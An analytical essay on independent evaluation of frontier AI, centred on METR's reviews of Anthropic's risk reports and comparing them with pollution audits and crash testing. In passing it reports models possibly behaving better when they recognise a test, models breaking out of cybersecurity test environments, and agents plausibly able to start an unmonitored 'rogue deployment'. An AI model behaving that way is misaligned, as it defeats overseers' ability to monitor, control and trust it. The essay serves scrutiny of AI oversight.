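An argument like this is strongest when no single mistake could undermine all of its claims. Suppose each of three claims has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If one mistake would undermine all three, the chance could be as high as 10%.

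In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but doubted that this applied to simple thoughts about bad goals or being in a test. Anthropic had relied on the claim when judging the model's motives and its own monitoring, so METR thought those judgements might be overconfident too. METR still agreed with the report's overall conclusion, based partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities.

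### Five reviews compared

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control, and what it removed | METR's verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, an internal review, sample test data, interviews | Cut some technical details from its own report and asked METR to judge the cuts | Risk very low; some reasoning possibly overconfident | Anthropic revised the report, and METR's list of issues shrank from 23 to 12 |
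| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The full report, including five non-public passages, and other materials | Kept the five passages out of the public version | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak | Anthropic sent METR a revised report |
| May 2026: automated research, from the February risk report | The report and non-public materials | No redactions reported | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Anthropic planned a revised report |
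| October 2026: misalignment, from the August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part; removed nothing | Risk probably low; report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | METR made minor edits to its review |
| November 2026: automated research, from the August risk report | The private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of research | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed by July | Anthropic said five days later that it had met its threshold, citing expected future models |

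The 2025 review was unusually thorough for a first attempt. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also compared the public and private versions and judged that Anthropic's cuts were reasonable and clearly marked. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the information it had cut about how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Readers know what the checklist asked, but METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

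Between drafts, the number of issues METR listed fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor. A few issues on the final list were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than half of the original ones. The revisions improved the report, but they also meant the public never saw the weaker version. For the next two reports, METR reviewed both the original and the revision, and recommended that readers start with its review of the original.

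The March review relied heavily on evidence from after the model's release. METR worried that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This was sensible evidence to use, but it doesn't exist yet when a developer decides whether to release a model.

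The absence of known incidents was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it depends as much on how well people look for incidents as on how well the model behaves. In August, Anthropic discovered that one of four break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but Anthropic had taken seven months to notice a serious incident involving nearly the same model.

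In May METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low, but rejected most of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had cited a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field.

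A company could truthfully summarise all three reviews as "METR agrees that the risk is very low". For the May review, that summary would omit that METR's agreement was based largely on its own reasoning.

### October 2026: a low risk that depends on limited abilities

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also included Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which is not an independent opinion.

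Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

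Anthropic and its competitors are trying to make their models more capable, so the argument that risk is low because a model's abilities are limited becomes weaker with each release and will eventually fail. Good alignment training and monitoring could keep the risk low even then. A company that wanted acceptance for its current models could rely on their limited abilities without having made much progress on alignment training or monitoring, and its rating would be the same.

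METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review therefore had limited power, in the sense used earlier for tests, and METR's agreement should reassure readers less than the verdict alone would suggest. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Even with that limited access, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them out, since detailed examples of monitoring failures could help an attacker. But as a result, the public saw a more flattering picture of the monitoring than METR did, and learned of the difference only because METR mentioned it.

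Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after receiving the company's comments and kept all of its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic will allow a critical review to be published. But even if a veto is never used, reviewers who know about it may soften their wording in advance. Readers also see only the reviews that were not vetoed.

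### November 2026: how fast the research was going

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the August report. That section is about the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for such a speed-up. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

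The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI was speeding up research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

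The public sentence was probably Anthropic's honest best guess, since its central estimate was below two. But readers could not have known from it that the estimate was so close to two, or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed that threshold.

On the same day, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing Anthropic's researchers and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though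 they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR used models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

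METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on these figures. It assumes that the line is a doubling of the pace caused by AI, and it ignores any help AI gave in the earlier period. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If the pace tripled, AI multiplied it by about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). The line falls inside METR's range of uncertainty, so the rest of the evidence is needed to determine which side Anthropic was on.

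Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the public version, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

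The redactions do not look like an attempt to suppress bad news. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, including the awkward one about the threshold, and the missing evidence would help a sceptic attack those conclusions as well as help METR support them. Anthropic's reason is also plausible, since any competitor would value a detailed account of what speeds up AI research.

METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. But they can't assume the worst about it, as they would if a seller stayed silent about a box of apples, because trade secrets would explain the redactions whatever the evidence showed. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

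Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. That division would have been one of the better measures of the company's priorities, and outsiders cannot estimate it from benchmark scores. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR received more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

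In reporting the result, AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is a fair headline, but METR's figure is for tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR was unsure how far it applied to anything broader.

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, and the company said it had based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

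METR's findings could have influenced this decision, because Anthropic must have seen them before publication in order to redact them, but the timing does not show that they caused it. Anthropic may have been reaching the same view from its own data. It also had a legal reason to be careful, since investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing. Anthropic did not concede METR's point, which concerned models that already existed in July.

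### METR's report on four developers

When METR reviews a risk report, it starts from the developer's conclusion and looks for weaknesses in the argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR instead started from a danger it had chosen itself. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to intentionally cause harm.

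The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence would appear in the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not held back anything important to its conclusions. This was a better result for readers than the November assessment, but the companies probably had fewer trade secrets at stake, because METR was asking about the control of agents rather than methods for speeding up research.

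According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. In the same spring, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The two findings are compatible, since a minimal rogue deployment falls far short of a catastrophe, but the first sounds far more worrying. A reader who had seen only the reviews of Anthropic's reports would have had a calmer impression of METR's views.

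Evaluators also need to impress their donors. In the progress report, METR described its study as "the most rigorous independent assessment" so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may be true, but METR's donors are more likely to support an evaluator that finds something striking. This gives METR a reason to look for failures, which partly offsets its need to stay on good terms with the companies, but it could also tempt METR to exaggerate a finding.

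### Access like an employee's

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious people or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions.

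Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms of METR's reviews. Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

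These terms are a clear improvement on the veto that Anthropic held over the October review, which METR had agreed to before the announcement. They are also narrower than the right to redact anything non-public that applied to the November assessment, which began in August. That assessment is therefore little evidence of how the new terms will work. Much will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories, since it could describe many facts about training as facts about architecture.

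METR reserves the right to disclose that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest. In the November assessment, it reported that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

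Besides METR, Anthropic works with two other embedded evaluators: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and admits that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids this problem by refusing fees, but few organisations can raise $71 million in donations for such work.

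Access does not guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the people practising it.

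### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

METR discloses that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The financial links are less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the research centre from which METR emerged and a RAND Corporation programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but cannot prove it.

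Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and he and three others wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed in 2025. None of this shows that anyone changed a review. But METR bans donations from the staff of AI companies and not from investors in those companies, and a professional auditor would probably have to follow a stricter rule.

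Gyges also doubts that METR can do the job with about 35 employees, when Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks. With so few people, METR has to be selective, and its two reviews of the August risk report covered misalignment and automated research. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revealed there that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build a biological weapon had not been running on 133 million chats with contractors. METR's two reviews did not cover that section, though SecureBio may be better qualified to assess the subject, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself.

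Gyges considers METR's lack of legal authority the least important objection, though it may be the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, who work for the government. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's defenders can point to what it has published. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" while the company held a veto, reported the miscounted survey answer, and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. An evaluator afraid of losing access or unwilling to embarrass its friends would be unlikely to have published these criticisms. Two of METR's harshest judgements and the new terms that removed the veto appeared after Gyges wrote.

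A sceptic can answer that METR has never rejected Anthropic's overall verdict on risk, and that criticising the argument is much easier for an evaluator than rejecting the conclusion. But the conclusions may have been right. The five reviews cannot settle whether METR is independent, because a captured evaluator and an honest one would both agree with a company whose models were low-risk. The disagreement about the threshold is the best evidence of independence so far, since it concerned a conclusion with consequences under Anthropic's own policy, and METR took the less convenient side.

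METR's involvement has also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed, independently of METR's verdicts. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for break-ins and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed the omission in August only because it was gathering material to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

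The episode supports the idea that a company that wants outsiders to trust it will look harder for its own faults. But METR cannot order Anthropic to change what it does, as a bank supervisor can with a bank. It can only tell the public that it disagrees, as long as Anthropic keeps giving it access. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR could easily afford this with $71 million in new commitments, and the review would address the part of the criticism that METR can fix without Anthropic's permission.

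## Arrangements that reward finding failures

Most auditors depend on the companies they examine even more than METR depends on Anthropic, because the companies choose and pay them. In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let four economists run an experiment that ended this dependence at about half of the participating plants, picked at random. Auditors then reported far more violations at those plants, and the plants polluted less.

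### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an attempt to change an audit system that looked strict on paper. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

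Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the economists that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them. If a plant and its auditor had already agreed on the result, the auditor had no reason to spend money on measurements and could charge less than an honest firm.

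The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of them under new rules. The economists randomly assigned an auditor to each of those 233 plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

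Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The percentages below come from the study's estimates for all pollutants combined.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditors | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit when engineers repeated them | 55.7% | 61.5% |
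| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports. The falsification had been quite careful. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors chosen by the plants had put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit.

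Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors. The threat of repeat measurements was also cheap to maintain because few visits had to be checked. With a 20% chance of a check on each visit, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits would have had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being checked at least once.

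About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants that produced them had long records of violations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the worst consequences if auditors reported honestly.

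Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy pay, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depends on the others. If auditors face repeat checks but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If a regulator assigns auditors at random but keeps the fee too low, the auditors cannot afford to take measurements. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is weaker evidence that it helped in its own right, because something else could have changed at the same time. A government that copies only one of these measures may not get the same result.

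The experiment also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for plants to find ways to bribe auditors they had not chosen. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment just for the day. The engineers' unannounced visits would have caught some of this, but an audit system that gives notice of every visit still lets plants stage their compliance.

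### The small overlap crash test

Gujarat's auditors already had the right test but lacked an incentive to carry it out. The problem for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) was that carmakers had learned to pass the existing tests. The insurers that fund the institute pay for injuries, so they save money when it finds a way that cars hurt people and carmakers fix the flaw.

By 2012, nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal crash tests, yet frontal crashes still killed more than 10,000 people a year in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet. In the government's test, the full width of the car hits a barrier. In the older test from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 40% of the width does. IIHS found many real crashes in which only a front corner had struck something, such as a tree or another car. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that these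 small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in the front seats. In these crashes, the impact largely misses the structures that carmakers design to crumple and absorb energy.

IIHS therefore crashed cars into a rigid barrier at 40 mph, with only the driver's-side 25% of the front end hitting it. Claims Journal (2012) lists the first results, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4. Expensive cars with excellent scores on the old tests had a serious weakness that those tests could not detect.

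Carmakers responded quickly by strengthening the frame around the driver and extending the structures behind the bumper outwards. Many also changed their side airbags, because IIHS ratings depended partly on whether the airbags covered far enough forward. By 2016, 13 carmakers had altered the structure of nearly 100 models, and most of those models then earned a good rating.

IIHS next checked whether automakers had improved only the side it tested. In *Small overlap gap* (2016), it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson also earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The others ranged from acceptable to poor.

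The economic models of measured and unmeasured work would predict this focus on the driver's side, but it was also partly sensible. The passenger seat is often empty, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and most of the first midsize cars it tested did well. A published test can greatly improve a product and still leave a gap just beyond what it measures. IIHS found this gap on the passenger's side by crashing cars in a way their makers had not prepared for.

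### Who chooses the auditor and the tests

AI developers are about to acquire auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of protection for its most advanced models:

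- controls that monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, including hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The accord is voluntary and set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines with the administration's AI task force. They promised to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The White House named no one else who would choose the auditors, so each company will presumably choose its own. The auditors have no deadline for finishing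 their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Question | Gujarat's new rules | IIHS crash test | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor or tester? | Researchers, at random | Carmakers have no say | The company |
| Who pays? | A central pool | Insurers | Presumably the company |
| Who checks the work? | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | Anyone with a crash laboratory and the published rules | Nobody named |
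| Who receives the results? | The regulator and the plant | The public | A committee of the company's board |
| What can follow a failure? | Fines, closure or loss of electricity | Bad publicity and lost sales | The board makes sure the company fixes it |

The accord resembles the system that failed in Gujarat, but lacks its state certification of auditors and its three-year limit. Donald Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Winning acceptance is clearly one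 purpose of the audits, though Zuckerberg could reply that confidence will last only if the technology works.

There are three reasons to expect better results than in Gujarat. The auditors may be large firms with reputations to protect, rather than small ones selling reports for a few hundred dollars. Independent directors will receive the auditors' findings. The signatories also left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law, which gives them a reason to show that the voluntary version works. But an auditor's reputation is limited protection. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

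Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI companies than for textile plants. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment each year, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and some of those have close ties to one developer. A public body could instead approve a list of auditors, check their conflicts of interest, and assign one to each company for a fixed term. Even with only three or four auditors on the list, none could win its next contract by being lenient.

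The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of auditor. An auditor who only confirms that a company's controls meet the company's own standards could find no problems even if the model does something those standards don't cover. Following the example of the crash test, an auditor could start from actual failures. During 2026, models from several developers got out of their test environments and into other people's systems, so an auditor might first look for ways out of those environments, including ones the developer had not thought of.

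Auditors also have to decide how much to tell developers in advance. If IIHS had announced that it would toss a coin for each car to decide which side to test, a car strengthened on only one side would have failed half the time. AI evaluators can do something similar by publishing the kinds of failure they will look for but choosing the scenarios after the model is finished. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. However, outsiders cannot inspect a secret test, and the approach may not work for long if models recognise that they are being tested, whatever the scenario.

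### Who pays

Auditors in Gujarat were paid from a central pool, so they earned the same amount whatever they concluded. AI developers could fund a similar pool through a compulsory levy proportional to their revenue or computing power. METR relies on donations, which avoid the same conflict of interest but let donors decide how much scrutiny there is.

Paying verifiers from a separate fund does not help much if the company still chooses them. In 2008, after the financial crisis exposed flawed credit ratings, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would collect their fees upfront. An agency could then give a low rating without losing its fee for that job, but the company could still take its next bond to a more generous agency.

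How much auditors are paid also matters. The ordinary fee in Gujarat was too low to pay for honest measurements, and an AI auditor with a small budget may have to rely on the developer's own test results. METR spent months of staff time on one question, how fast Anthropic's research was going. If six companies each want a thorough audit of cybersecurity, biological risks and the models' own behaviour, there will probably be more work than the existing specialists can do. The companies could then hire general consultants, who would meet the 31 December deadline but might learn the subject on the job.

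Auditors could also earn a bounty for each fault they find, as many software companies already pay independent researchers. A bounty gives auditors the strongest reason to look hard, but also a reason to report trivial faults, split one fault into several, or argue that an odd answer could lead to catastrophe. Developers then have to sort the reports, which may delay sound systems. Gujarat's scheme avoided this problem by paying auditors for readings that matched a repeat measurement, so they had no more to gain from inventing pollution than from hiding it.

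A second team could check an AI auditor's tests in the same way, by rerunning a random fifth of them. It could tell whether a model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests, but it could do little to check a conclusion such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", because nobody can measure the true risk. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore reward the measurable parts of their work, and could draw their effort away from the rest. A regulator might do better to use repeat checks to catch fabrication, and pay a flat fee for judgement.

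### Access and protection for outside researchers

An auditor needs access to things ordinary customers can't see, such as a version of the model without safeguards or the records of earlier incidents. METR now works inside Anthropic under negotiated terms, but most outside researchers have no such arrangement. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that governments support external assurers' access to systems, documentation and components, and develop "mechanisms to establish justified trust in AI assurers". Access should come with such mechanisms because the information that helps an honest evaluator could also help a thief or a rival.

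Researchers without an agreement can still test products that anyone can use, and people have found many of the tricks that defeat chatbots' safeguards this way. But developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round those safeguards, so a researcher who tests them may lose the account or, in the worst case, be sued. In 2024 more than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows agreed rules.

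Government policy gives researchers partial protection. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to use the main federal computer crime law to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It may also not cover testing a model for bias or dangerous medical advice, which is safety research but hardly computer security. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access after a release, and not to retaliate against them for testing and publishing, if the evaluators meet certain conditions.

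Finding a flaw helps only if somebody can act on it. In software security, a researcher usually tells the developer privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The deadline encourages the developer to act quickly, and researchers have a reason to keep looking because they can get credit for what they find. This practice needs some changes for AI, because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too. Telling only one developer leaves the others exposed, so a shared office that passes reports to all of them would be useful.

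AI flaws are also harder to confirm than ordinary bugs, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one run out of 200 and the developer tries the prompt 50 times, the developer has a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. A company could then sincerely dismiss a real fault as a false alarm. Researchers can help by reporting how many runs they did and how many failed, which Waymo's self-assessment and many system cards left out.

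A safe harbour has to exclude conduct that does harm whatever the researcher's motive, such as copying customers' private messages or publishing working instructions for a weapon. Companies will want broader exclusions than researchers will. But if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, the safe harbour will give the least protection to researchers whose findings would most embarrass the company.

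### Who may publish, and what a report should disclose

A right to look for failures achieves little if nobody hears about them. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the terms that Mascellino and Reuters describe include no duty to publish. Directors can act on a private report, and an auditor may write more frankly for them than for the public. But customers, and other companies that might have the same fault, will learn only what the company decides to tell them.

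Outsiders face a similar problem with the US government's own tests. They currently cannot tell whether a model that has been through the process passed a strong test, passed a weak one, or failed. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for officials to examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Officials have no product to sell and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework was confidential, and asked the president to release it. Individual results may well need to stay secret, but the government could probably publish the testing rules without helping an attacker.

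*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record to accompany any evaluation of an AI system. The card would state who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company or others selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It would also explain the main choices, assumptions and limitations. One useful entry is the obsolescence criteria, the changes to a model or its use that would make the findings out of date. Waymo's school bus fault came with a software update, and an AI developer can likewise change a model's safeguards or tools long after an audit.

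Staufer and colleagues scored how fully 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 disclosed each item, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive).

| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were selected and paid | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information about who chose and paid the evaluators, and the other three gave only a little. Gujarat's experience suggests that readers need this information most. Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, and their writers may have thought the answer was obvious. But reports by METR and Britain's AI Security Institute also scored 0 on this item, and neither organization has an apparent reason to hide the answer. METR's more recent reviews disclose much more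 about its terms and conflicts of interest.

An audit card does not make an auditor independent. A company could hire a friendly firm, disclose this on the card, and still get full marks, because the scores measure disclosure rather than quality. But the disclosure would let readers discount the result. The card would also make it harder to leave out how the auditor was chosen, because a blank space on a standard form is easier to notice than an omission from a long report. This would restore one of the conditions for unravelling. Staufer and colleagues accept that companies may redact sensitive entries, but the name of whoever chose the auditor is unlikely to be a trade secret.

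### Compulsory reports of failures

Audits check a sample of a system's behaviour, so some failures will appear only in use. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars under its Standing General Order. The order is one reason outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates. It also contributed to the criminal case against Cruise for not disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

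Even compulsory crash reports need some interpretation, because the company with the most cars on the road will usually report the most crashes. IIHS therefore wanted developers to publish their mileage as well. According to NHTSA, the institute also recommended changes to improve the quality of the data the order collects. The order covers only crashes, so its reports would not have included the illegal passes that Austin's bus cameras recorded.

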